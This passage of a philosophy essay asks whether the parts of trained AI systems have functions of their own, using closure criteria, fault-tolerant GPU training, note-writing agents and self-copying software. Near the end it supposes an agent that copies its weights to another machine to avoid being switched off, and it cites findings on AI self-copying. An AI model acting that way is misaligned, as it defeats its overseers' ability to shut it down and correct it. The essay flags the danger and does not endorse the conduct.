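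| Intention-based | the maker or user intends it to move the hands | nobody need intend anything, unless Searle is right |
| Persistence | moving the hands helps to keep wheels of this kind in production | a theory of artifacts, so it gives no verdict |

### Is a derived function a lesser one?

On every theory in the table, the wheel has a real function, which helps explain why the wheel is there and lets us call a wheel with a broken tooth defective. So "derived" cannot mean "less real", and defenders of the organizational account agree.

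A derived function also does not always depend on what a particular person has in mind. A factory worker may cut wheels without knowing what they are for, and a watch's owner may not know that it contains any. If Millikan or Hurshman is right, the wheel's function depends on patterns of copying and use that no single person controls. People's purposes still shape those patterns, so the wheel's function depends on our ends in a way that a heart's does not.

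The word "derived" still refers to that dependence. The dependence would make the wheel's function a lesser one only if functions mattered more when they served the thing that has them. Someone may well believe this about a sheep or a tree, whose welfare can give us reasons to act. But that is a belief about value, and Mossio and his co-authors designed their theory to work without such beliefs.

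## Where does a trained AI system stand?

Step 4 of the watch-versus-organism argument extends its conclusion about the watch to every machine in the same position. Whether a trained AI system is in that position depends on where its parts come from and what maintains them. One such system is a large language model, a neural network that a company has trained on text and runs as a chatbot. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give the example prompt "Elephants don't play", which the model continues with "chess", the word its training data make most likely.

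### What the system consists of

The weights are numbers, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. A program uses them to turn a prompt into text, mostly by multiplying and adding. The program runs on chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many multiplications at once. Electricity powers the chips and their cooling equipment, and staff keep everything working.

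The table applies C1 to C3 to each of these. It treats the weights, program and chips as the system, and power and staff as outside help.

| Component | What produces it | What keeps it in being | C1: helps maintain the system | C2: system helps produce and maintain it | C3: system produces different parts with different jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | a training program, using data and a measure of error | stored copies | no | only by reloading copies | no |
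| Program | software engineers, often with AI tools | stored copies and updates | partly | only by reloading copies | no |
| Chips | factories | cooling, resets, repair and replacement | partly | partly, through resets | no |
| Power | power stations | continuous supply | partly | no | no |
| Staff | upbringing and training | their own bodies | yes | no | no |

The answer for C3 is the same in every row because C3 concerns the whole system, which makes none of its own parts. The weights fail C1 because they determine the chatbot's answers, which don't cool the chips or restart the program. The program comes a little closer to meeting C1, since it includes routines that restart the system after a fault. The chips run those routines, and the power keeps the cooling on.

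An AI system's need for outside power does not count against it, because closure does not require isolation from the surroundings. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, takes the same view of closure. The problem is in the C2 column, because a system that reloads a stored copy or resets a chip is restoring a part that something else made.

### Two weights that shape each other

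Kant required the parts of a natural purpose to be causes and effects of one another's form. The wheels of a watch never shape one another in this way, but the weights of an AI system seem to during training, because the value each weight ends up with depends on the values of the others.

Suppose a network has only two weights. It multiplies its first input by the first weight and its second input by the second, then adds the results. The inputs are 1 and 2, and the right answer is 10. If the weights start at 1 and 2, the output is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, which is 5 too low.

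A common training rule changes each weight by a small fraction of the error, multiplied by that weight's input. If the fraction is 0.1, the error is 5, and the inputs are 1 and 2, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.5 and the second by 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1. The weights are now 1.5 and 3, and the output is 7.5, so the error has halved to 2.5. Another round takes the weights to 1.75 and 3.5 and the output to 8.75. Further rounds bring the weights closer to 2 and 4, which give the target output of 10.

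If the second weight starts at 3 instead of 2, the output is 7, the error is 3, and the first weight rises by 0.3 instead of 0.5, even though its own value and input are the same. The first weight also affects how much the second changes. If the first weight starts at 3 and the second at 2, the output is again 7, and the second weight rises by 0.6 instead of 1.

The weights in a network with several layers depend on one another even more closely. If the output is the input times the first weight times the second, then the correction to the first weight is proportional to the second, so the first gets no correction when the second is 0.

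This looks like closure, and it may qualify under a literal reading of the later definition, which concerns constraints that produce or maintain one another. Within a single round of training, the second weight stays fixed while it helps determine the output, and the program uses that output to calculate the first weight's new value. A table of which weight makes which would then have a 1 for each weight's effect on the other.

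The resemblance weakens once the table includes everything else training requires. The right answer, 10, came from the training data. If the data had given 4 instead, the same two weights would have fallen, by 0.1 and 0.2. Engineers chose the measure of error and the fraction 0.1, and a training program did the arithmetic. The data, the measure and the program help to make the weights, but the weights make none of them. In the table, these three would have 1s in their rows but nothing in their columns, like a watch's case, which keeps dust off the wheels.

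A defender of AI functions could reply that C2 requires a system to supply only *some* of the constraints on its parts. The two weights would then be like the two plastic parts of a RepRap printer that help to replace each other, and the data and program would merely be useful to them. But the plastic parts wear out and need replacing, whereas a weight lasts without the other weight. If the training program stops after one round, the weights stay at 1.5 and 3, so training changes their values but does not keep them in existence.

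The weights also fail C1. A network that gives the wrong answer, 5, lasts as long as one that gives the right answer, 10. By contrast, a misshapen enzyme may leave a cell's membrane unrenewed, and the cell may then die. Training adjusts the weights towards a target, but the network's survival doesn't depend on reaching it unless somebody outside decides to discard a network that misses.

Barandiaran and Almendros reach a similar conclusion about agency. They hold that a language model is not an autonomous agent because it is not the product of its own activity and does not generate its own norms or goals. They add that the model's activity does not even directly affect the model. That is right about a model in ordinary use, whose weights stay the same whatever it answers, but less accurate about training, in which the network's output of 5 helped to determine the next weights. Their point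 about norms also holds during training, since the network's output did not make 10 the right answer.

### What wears out and what does not

Mossio and colleagues point out that a cell has to renew its proteins continuously because they decay so fast. But using one of an AI system's weights does not wear it out, because the program multiplies by the number without changing it.

The weights of a trained AI system are constraints in the technical sense, because they direct a calculation that does not alter them. But they do not need the rest of the system to rebuild them, whereas most of a cell is occupied with that kind of work. In this respect the weights resemble the parts of an ideal watch that never wear out.

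A GPU's memory stores each digit of the weights as an electric charge that leaks away, so a circuit has to rewrite it many times a second. This circuit continuously renews the weights, but they do not renew it in return. If the power fails, the program loads a fresh copy of the weights from a disk. Engineers save such copies throughout training. As *MoFa* (2025) describes, each one includes the weights and the rest of the training state, such as the settings of the random-number generators, so that a run can continue from where it stopped.

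Unlike numbers, chips break, and they break often during large training runs. In 2024 Meta reported that a 54-day run training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, about once every three hours. Hardware failures caused 78% of the interruptions, but automated recovery kept the run productive more than 90% of the time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) repeats the main figures.

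*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta's engineers. It describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. Hardware again accounted for 78% of the interruptions, and the GPUs' main memory was the most frequent cause, with 155 of 678. Software removed faulty servers from the job and handled servers whose operating system had locked up, usually by rebooting them.

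Staff had to track down other faults themselves. In 37 interruptions, the calculations had gone wrong, sometimes without an error message. Staff traced these errors to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers worked out which server had held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools, and the network's other weights played no part in finding it.

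Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs will have a failure every 18 minutes. If all the GPUs had to stop and restart together, recovery would take 10 of those minutes and leave 8, or 44% of the time, for training. They instead divide the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others go on training. The restarting group copies the model's current state directly from GPUs in the healthy groups. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, the stall fell to 3 minutes and the productive share of the time rose to 80%.

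This is the closest that current training systems come to healing, and it recalls Kant's remark that when a creature loses a part, neighboring parts can make up for the loss. However, the healthy groups supply only numbers. The failed GPU itself is replaced with one of the spares Meta had already bought, whereas a tree grows a new leaf from material it has taken in.

Software can recover from some faults by itself even in a much smaller cluster. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a language model on 504 GPUs in 63 servers, three of them spares. If restarting the program is enough to clear a fault, the software retries automatically. If a GPU needs a reset or a server needs a reboot, the software takes that server out of use and moves the job to a spare. Four of 12 automatic retry sequences succeeded, compared with 12.5% of recoveries by hand, and typical downtime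 fell from 3.3 hours to 1.9. Twelve sequences are too few to show how much better the automatic method is. Operators also withdrew servers on their own judgment, because some had slowed down without reporting an error, and staff from five organizations shared the monitoring.

Published figures differ widely on how many failures a restart can fix. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, while a separate study of 256 GPUs put the share at 73%. The remaining hardware faults require a reset, a repair or a new part, and people must do the repairs and replacements. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a report from IBM that 2% to 5% of its hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. After the developers of the Chinese model TeleChat2 tightened their inspections and their standards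 for replacing hardware, their core equipment ran for an average of four days between failures, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025).

A training cluster can therefore tolerate faults and switch to spare parts, but it makes no parts. Its chips are like the wheels of a watch that a repairer services every year, except that software handles the first few minutes of a breakdown. People do the repairs, but as the comparison with the dialysis patient showed, the decisive fact is that no component of the system makes another, apart from copying numbers.

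### Functions from training and from use

On the organizational account, then, the parts of a trained AI system have no intrinsic functions. They might still have derived ones, as a watch's wheel does, but this is harder to establish. A watchmaker knows what each wheel is for, whereas engineers choose a neural network's size and training method, and its inner mechanisms then emerge from training. For example, a group of weights might come to respond whenever a sentence is a question, though nobody put it there to do this and perhaps nobody knows that it does.

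Hurshman concluded in 2024 that the components of such opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the beliefs about components that those intentions would require. If that is right, the parts of a language model have neither an intrinsic function nor the ordinary derived kind that the parts of a watch have, although the model as a whole still has the function its makers intend.

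*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference, defends the opposite view. A system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the deployment function of the whole, even if nobody knows about the component. The paper gives the example of ancient Roman concrete, which resists seawater unusually well because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans could not have imagined these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. On this view, the minerals had the function of forming the plates because the plates made the concrete survive.

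The example is persuasive, and it fits other things people use without understanding them. Brewers relied on yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it existed. But the deployment account is also supposed to explain malfunction, and this is harder. On this account, a component malfunctions if it fails to make its characteristic contribution. A batch of Roman concrete without the minerals is defective compared with other batches. A language model is often the only one of its kind, so "characteristic" has to mean what the component usually does from one prompt to the next. A component that usually detects questions then malfunctions when it misses one, but a component that has never done anything useful can't malfunction, because it has no function.

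Others look to the history of the weights instead. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) builds on the selected-effects account and on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's proposal that learning from feedback can give things functions, as natural selection does. In both learning and natural selection, something has features that affect an environment, and feedback from the environment determines which features last. A feature's function is the effect that caused it to last. In the two-weight example, the training program keeps changing the weights until they reach 2 and 4, then stops changing them because they produce the right answer.

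Butlin's own example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it comes to occur when it processes pictures of pandas. Training tends to preserve the weights through which that pattern leads to the answer "panda", so those weights acquire the function of producing that answer. Butlin admits that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect, since selection acts on a population and learning acts on a single system. In the two-weight example, the program calculated a correction and applied it, without choosing between rival pairs of weights.

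The accounts give different answers when people use a model for something other than its training task. Suppose training preserved a group of weights because they helped predict the next word, and a clinic now uses the model to answer questions about medicines. Suppose also that, by an extremely unlikely accident, a faulty program fills another network with identical weights, and another clinic uses it in the same way.

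| Account | Function of the group in the trained network | Function of the group in the accidental network |
|---|---|---|
| Training as selection | helping to predict the next word | none |
| Deployment | helping to answer questions about medicines | helping to answer questions about medicines |
| Intention, as Hurshman applies it | none | none |
| Organizational | no intrinsic function | no intrinsic function |

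The case for deployment functions is that researchers who study the inside of a network mostly want to know why it succeeds or fails at its current use, and its training history matters less to them. This holds for someone correcting the clinic's model, but someone asking why the group of weights exists at all has to mention the training. What a heart does now, pumping, is usually also the effect that explains historically why hearts exist. In a neural network the two can differ much more easily, because its owner can quickly put it to a new use.

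Neither route makes the function of a weight intrinsic. Under the deployment account, the function comes from users. Butlin's account relies on feedback, which shaped the weights without anybody deciding what each one should do. But he also notes that the capacity to learn comes either from natural selection or from the design of artifacts, and people designed AlexNet's learning procedure and supplied the correct labels. Like wheels that a workshop copies from a successful pattern, the weights have a real function with a real history, but their makers set the standard of success.

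Natural selection also depends on something outside the animal, its environment, so it may seem unfair to count an external standard against the weights. But selection favors hearts whose pumping helps keep animals alive and reproducing, so the resulting standard mostly concerns the continuation of the animal and its line. A training program can favor anything an engineer can measure, including the correct labeling of pandas, which does nothing for the network.

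### Functions and goals

Butlin distinguishes functions from goals. He thinks AlexNet's weights have functions but that AlexNet has no goal, because its answers don't affect which picture it receives next. He contrasts it with a network that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, in which a program is trained with rewards instead of correct answers. Each move changes what appears on the screen next, and a move that earns nothing now may make a high score possible later.

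The Atari program learned such moves by estimating how much reward would eventually follow from each one. Suppose its estimate for a move is 0, and the move earns no points but leads to a position where the best next move has an estimate of 10. If the program discounts later rewards by a tenth per step, its first estimate was too low by 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so it raises that estimate. Repeated corrections carry the increase back to earlier moves in the sequence. According to Butlin, a system has a goal, and is an agent, if it produces its outputs because a process like this has made it sensitive to their consequences.

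On this view, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word has no goal, since its guesses in training do not affect the text it sees next. Developers now also train many models by reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps, and these models seem to meet Butlin's condition. He holds that such a system keeps its goal after its developers freeze the weights, because its outputs still result from the earlier learning.

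Butlin's position is compatible with the watch-versus-organism argument. A program that has learned by reinforcement to sacrifice a chess piece for a later win has a goal in Butlin's sense, but winning does not repair its chips or renew its weights. Mossio and Bich identify an organism's goal with its own continued existence. On Butlin's account, a goal can be anything that earns reward, so a system may pursue one skillfully and still have no parts that work to maintain it.

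### The loop through the customers

A company keeps its chatbot running because customers pay for good answers. Their money buys electricity, replaces failed GPUs and pays the staff. The weights produce those answers, so they help maintain the conditions that keep them loaded on working chips. This seems to give the weights the contribution to their own upkeep that they lacked in the table.

Most of the loop, however, lies outside the AI system. The company sells the answers, orders the GPUs and hires the technicians. If we apply C1 to C3 to the company, the weights do well. They help to maintain the company by earning money, and the company produced and preserves them. It also maintains data centers, a billing department and training programs, which help to keep it going in other ways. The weights thus have a function in the company's organization, much as a transformer can have one in the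 society that maintains it.

A company can maintain itself by ending a model's upkeep. When a newer model earns more, the company moves its GPUs to that model and retires the old one, even if the old one still answers as well as it ever did. A body also discards cells, but a cell's membrane and enzymes renew one another for as long as it lives. The retired model's weights and chips never renewed one another in any comparable way.

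The loop also makes a function depend on what customers reward. If people keep paying for a chatbot because it flatters them, then on Hurshman's persistence theory flattery is one of its functions, whatever its developers say it is for. On the deployment account, if people use the same chatbot to get accurate information, a component that makes it flatter them at the expense of accuracy does not contribute to its function. Both descriptions could help someone who wants to change the chatbot's behavior, and in both the standard comes from the people who pay for it or use it.

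Some companies run a chatbot at a loss and pay for it with investors' money. The loop that keeps the system running then depends on what investors expect it to earn as well as on its answers. If the money ran out, the chatbot would stop answering and the company might close, but the stored weights would be unaffected. A buyer could load them onto other chips years later and get the same answers, much as someone can wind a watch that has lain in a drawer for years.

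## What would have to change for an AI system to have functions of its own?

The parts of today's AI systems lack intrinsic functions because the systems' answers do not keep them in existence and because no part makes another. Engineers could try to change both facts. The conditions of the organizational account then become a list of changes to make:

1. What the system does must help to keep the system in existence.
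2. The system must produce and replace the structures that shape its activity.
3. Those structures must do different jobs and depend on one another.
4. The system must itself control when and how it produces them.

The first three changes correspond to C1, C2 and C3 and to the mutual dependence that closure requires. The fourth is Bich's regulatory control, though a part may be able to have an intrinsic function without it.

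### A test for each change

One could test for the first change by making the system do its work badly for a while and seeing whether its structures deteriorate. A cell's structures would, but a chatbot's weights last however bad its answers are. Barandiaran and Almendros say that ChatGPT lacks precariousness, the condition of having to keep acting to go on existing.

Engineers could make an AI system artificially precarious. For example, a program could erase the weights, and every copy of them, whenever fewer than 90% of the system's answers were right. Good answers would then help keep the weights in existence. A breeder who slaughters any sheep that grows poor wool creates a similar situation. Good wool helps keep a sheep alive, and the sheep grows the wool, so under C1 to C3 the quality of the wool has a function for the sheep. The weights would not gain a function this way, because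 nothing in the AI system produces weights.

The second change calls for a different test, which is to remove a structure and see whether the system replaces it without help. *A Matter of Time*, by Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson, includes this test in a six-step procedure for investigating closure. The investigator first chooses a phenomenon, a boundary and a period of time, then separates the constraints from the faster processes they channel, and then graphs which constraint produces, maintains or repairs which, along with whatever comes from outside. The fourth and fifth steps are to disturb each constraint and to interrupt it, to see whether the system restores it. The last is to repeat the analysis with other boundaries and time scales. The case for closure weakens if the experimenter or a host supplied the replacement.

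To test for the third change, one would permanently remove each structure in turn and watch the others. A watch stops without its mainspring, but its wheels do not decay any faster, whereas a cell without its enzymes soon loses its membrane as well. To test for the fourth, one would alter the conditions, perhaps by doubling the rate of wear, and see whether the system speeds up its repairs without anyone adjusting it.

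The table gives the likely results for an ordinary chatbot and the three kinds of current software that come closest to making these changes.

| System | 1. Activity helps keep it in existence | 2. Produces and replaces its structures | 3. Structures depend on one another | 4. Controls their production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with fixed weights | no | no | no | no |
| Agent that writes notes and tools | no | notes and tools only | notes and tools, to some extent | partly |
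| System that goes on learning in use | no | alters its weights but does not replace them | weights affect one another's values | partly |
| Program that copies itself | yes | files only | no | partly |

### Agents that write notes and tools

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching files, writing programs and running them. Some agents save notes that they read in later sessions, or write small programs, called tools, that they reuse. A note is a constraint in the technical sense, because it directs what the agent does and stays unchanged when the agent reads it. Such an agent therefore produces some of the structures that shape its activity.

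*Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) defines a kind of closure that an agent of this sort could have. Under this definition, roughly, a system determines itself if its output changes the parts of its own rule for producing output. The rule must have at least two such parts, and outside causes may still act on the system.

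A small program can illustrate the definition. It multiplies its input by one stored number, adds a second stored number, and uses the result to reset both. If the stored numbers are 2 and 1 and the input is 3, the output is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. If the program then resets the first number to the output minus 4 and the second to the output minus 5, they become 3 and 2, and the same input gives 3 × 3 + 2 = 11. In an agent, the input corresponds to a user's request, and the two stored numbers correspond to a note and a tool.

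The definition identifies something real, since the agent's earlier output helps explain its later behavior. But it does not cover upkeep, and the two numbers would stay in the computer's memory even if the program never ran again. Ohmura and colleagues deliberately set self-maintenance aside, and they distinguish production from the way gears, motors and hands make up a clock. Kant's contrast concerns production, so their closure could hold in a device he would have classed with the watch.

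López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a measure that takes production into account. It is based on a system's *interpreters*, the structures that turn a sign into an effect, as a cell's machinery turns its DNA sequence into proteins. They add up the importance of the interpreters that the system itself produces or maintains and that affect its work, then divide the sum by the importance of all its interpreters.

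In an invented example, an agent relies on its weights (importance 6), the program that runs them (3) and a tool that it wrote (1). Only the tool is its own work, so the index is 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1. If the agent also rewrote the program, the index would be 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, and if it retrained its weights as well, the index would reach its maximum, 10 ÷ 10 = 1, even though the agent had made no hardware. Adding the chips to the list with an importance of 10 would cut the index to 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. The result depends heavily on what the investigator lists, which is a good reason for the procedure in *A Matter of Time* to require a record of outside supplies. López-Díaz and Gershenson call the index a first approximation.

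### Systems that go on learning

Writing a note doesn't change an agent's weights, but some systems change the weights too. *From Text to Life* (2024) describes "self-rewarding" agents, which assess their own experiences and then train on the best of them. The network with two weights got its target of 10 from the training data, whereas a self-rewarding agent's weights help produce both the examples and the scores used to update them. The agent therefore contributes more to its own training than an ordinary network does, although people still supply the training program and the chips.

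Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, ask whether the system or its creator would evaluate the success of an AI system's actions. A self-rewarding agent scores its own answers, but if it drifts into giving them all full marks, training will preserve whatever it produces. Its answers may get worse, yet its weights will last exactly as long as before. A bacterium that swam away from sugar would starve, so its mistake counts against its own survival. The agent's scores are mistaken only by the standard of someone who wanted good answers.

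Learning in use therefore does not bring about the first change. An agent that earned money and paid for its own computing would come closer, but if anyone kept its weights on a disk, they would still exist after it stopped earning, as a commercial chatbot's weights do.

### Copying a file and building a machine

A program that copies itself makes the first change. If it has put copies on ten machines and somebody wipes nine, it survives because it copied itself. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the AI models it had tested could do many, but not all, of the tasks involved in copying themselves to new machines.

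*A Matter of Time* cites von Neumann's point that open-ended construction requires both a description and machinery that interprets it. An AI system's weights file is a description, and the program and chips are the machinery. Copying the file duplicates the description but not the machinery.

Copying an AI system's weights takes far fewer resources than making the chips that run them. A trillion weights of two bytes each fill two terabytes. A network link that carries ten billion bits a second can send them in about 27 minutes, and a hundred copies in less than two days. Copying the weights adds no chips, so the copies can run only if they share machines with other programs or displace them. Making more chips takes a factory, its suppliers and their workers.

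Copying can be a kind of upkeep, and cells rely on it. When one strand of a cell's DNA is damaged, enzymes rebuild it by copying the other strand. But the cell also makes those enzymes and the machinery that builds proteins, and before it divides it makes enough of both for its two daughter cells. A virus makes none of this machinery. It carries a description into a cell, and the cell does the copying. Soto and Sonnenschein argue that viruses are not agents because a virus cannot do anything functional by itself. Self-copying software depends on its host computers in much the same way.

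Hinrichs and colleagues studied self-copying in a "soup" of short computer programs. In some runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and multiplied. To detect this, the researchers calculated how many bits each byte would need if a coder used only the frequency of each symbol, then subtracted how many it needed after a compression program had found the repeats. In a soup of random bytes, both numbers are close to 8, so the difference is near 0. If copies of one program fill the soup, the first number might be 6 and the second 1, a difference of 5. In the study's runs, the difference rose from about 0 to a lasting plateau when self-copying began and stayed near 0 when it did not.

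The soup has heredity, because programs pass their structure on to their copies. Hinrichs and colleagues nevertheless give it a physical closure of zero. They infer this value from the fact that the programs run on ordinary computers, rather than measuring it, so the result cannot persuade anyone who doubts that closure needs a special kind of body.

### Does closure need a body?

Hinrichs and colleagues hold that a system with norms of its own must be able to fall apart. Their strings of dust fall apart as soon as the gas stops flowing, whereas a computer simulation of the same strings "can be suspended indefinitely". A program loses nothing when it is paused, so on their view nothing is at stake for it when it runs.

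Pausing is a poor test, however, because some organisms can pause too. A dry seed can stay dormant for years until it gets water, and a human embryo can stay frozen for years and then develop normally. While it is frozen, no part of it renews any other. A running program is also less secure than the contrast suggests, since a power cut would destroy it if there were no copy on a disk. A better test is whether an active system keeps working after its upkeep stops. An unfrozen embryo that stopped renewing its proteins would soon die, while today's software would go on working. But this difference depends on how engineers store software, and they could store it differently.

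Measurements have not settled the question either. Hinrichs and colleagues compared a pattern driven from outside, like the cells that form in heated liquid, with a chemical pattern that maintains itself. Two of their three measures separated the patterns in the opposite direction from what they had predicted, and the third, which measured closure, barely separated them (0.948 and 0.988). They therefore claim no measured difference in closure and suspect that their method tracked how active each pattern was.

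Seth (2025) argues more generally, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, that simulating a thing does not bring it about unless the thing is itself a computation. A computer can play chess, but "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." This refutes the idea that a simulated cell has functions merely because the real cell does, since the simulated membrane holds nothing in. It does not settle whether an agent's notes have functions, because an agent that writes a note is not simulating the writing. It stores a new note as physical charges on a disk, and that note changes what the agent does next.

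Soto and Sonnenschein rely instead on a difference in materials. They argue that software is independent of the hardware that runs it, while the functions of a living thing are inseparable from the materials it consists of. This is too strong as a claim about single functions, since a mechanical heart can pump blood. Even if a function were inseparable from its material, that would not be enough to make it intrinsic. Seth describes programmable chips whose circuits the engineer Adrian Thompson had optimized. Some worked only with a particular spatial layout, and others only at certain room temperatures. Their function depended on their material, but the chips did not make or repair themselves. Soto and Sonnenschein make a stronger argument when they add that an AI agent could not produce its own hardware.

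Another argument concerns thinking. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that an organism has to work out what is relevant to it, and so turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one, before it can apply any rules. In the abstract of a talk, Jaeger says that no algorithm can do this and that relevance arises from a system manufacturing itself. Even if he is right about algorithms, the argument shows only that software lacks a kind of cognition, while the question here is whether software can manufacture itself.

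Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, treats closure as a pattern that can occur in any material. She argues that when a principle appears in similar form in systems made of different materials, calling it a mere metaphor amounts to rejecting evidence. Her principle is sound, and the organizational account does not require carbon. But she describes constraints as the "internal rules and processes" that give a system its order, and in a table she lists plants, economies, AI systems and balls of plasma alike as autonomous. A watch also has internal order, so order alone is not enough for closure. The structures that keep a watch or an AI system in order would also have to make one another, and a list of shared behaviors cannot show whether they do.

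A hypothetical agent illustrates the dispute. Suppose its computer deletes every note and tool after seven days. Each day, one tool rewrites the notes that are about to expire. The notes include instructions for building that tool, and the agent follows them whenever the tool expires or someone deletes it. If the tool stays missing, the notes expire within a week. If someone deletes both the tool and the notes, neither comes back.

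The notes and the tool do different jobs, each helps to renew the other, and both disappear without upkeep. Engineers imposed the expiry rule, but being designed does not prevent a bacterium from having intrinsic functions, so it is hard to see why it should matter here. Read literally, C1 to C3 imply that the notes and the tool have intrinsic functions within the small system they form. The weights, the chips and the staff would be merely useful to that system, as oxygen is to an animal.

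A defender could reply in two ways. The first is to insist on a physical body, which excludes the case but needs a justification that the pausing argument does not provide. The second is to point out that the weights and chips write the tool, under the direction of the notes, and that the notes and tool do nothing to maintain the weights or chips. In a cell, DNA directs the making of proteins, but the machinery that carries out its instructions belongs to the same closed set, so the notes and tool are more like a gene without a cell. The second reply is better because it explains why hardware matters. The chips do the producing, whatever they are made of.

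The second reply is not conclusive, because C2 requires a system to supply only some of the constraints on its parts. But it does show that the invented agent would achieve little, since its notes might have functions within their own loop while the weights that answer users' questions would not. For the weights to have functions too, the loop would have to include whatever produces and runs them, which eventually includes chips. Such a system would raise the same questions as any machine that builds its own parts.

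Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, describe how acting on the surroundings becomes partly separate from building the body in some animals. In the simplest organisms, the two are aspects of one organization, and the same chemistry does both. Some larger animals that depend on movement have a specialized system for sensing and moving. It works largely independently of the body's chemistry, but the body still has to build and feed it. An AI agent resembles that system without a body that builds it. Moreno and Etxeberria leave open whether agency could rest on principles other than those found in organisms.

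### What would not follow

Lacking intrinsic functions does not limit how effectively a system can pursue a goal. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, separate behavioral autonomy, which concerns how a system acts, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how it produces itself. An AI agent can have a great deal of behavioral autonomy without any constitutive autonomy. In a test that Salpekar and colleagues reported in 2026, software kept a training job on 98,000 GPUs running despite repeated failures, although no part of that system made another part.

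*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) compares an AI system's objectives to the function of a bed. People impose the function on the bed, while the wood keeps its natural properties, such as being able to burn or rot. The comparison fits where the objectives come from but is misleading about behavior, because an agent can search for a way around whatever blocks its task, while a bed does nothing to get itself slept in.

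An agent may even act to preserve itself. If its task is to finish a report and it foresees that being switched off would prevent this, it may try to stay on, for instance by copying its weights to another machine. Morris takes such behavior as a sign of something universal, and regards preserving autonomy and continuing to operate as prerequisites of intelligence. On the organizational account, the behavior is much less significant, because the agent stays on only to finish the report and has no further reason to do so afterward. A cell's continued existence does not serve some other task in this way. The agent's conduct might still be dangerous, whether or not its parts have functions of their own. Soto and Sonnenschein deny that AI systems are likely to become agents, but they consider the systems' possible harmful consequences the pressing problem and favor regulation.

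Having functions of its own would not make a system an agent. *A Matter of Time* treats autonomy, meaning that a system makes and maintains its own constraints, as a weaker condition than agency, which also requires the system to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. A very simple cell in constant conditions might be autonomous without being an agent.

Having intrinsic functions would not make a system conscious either. Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, "but not necessarily all" of them. He distinguishes this from biopsychism, the view that every living thing is conscious. If Seth is right, a machine could undergo all four changes, count as alive, and still feel nothing, as may be true of an oak. Inferring consciousness from intrinsic functions would require something like biopsychism.

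The inference that a system without intrinsic functions cannot be conscious needs a further premise, that consciousness depends on life or self-production. Two commentaries on Seth's paper question premises of this kind. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. If the right computation were enough for consciousness, which Seth doubts, an AI system could be conscious even if all its parts had only derived functions.
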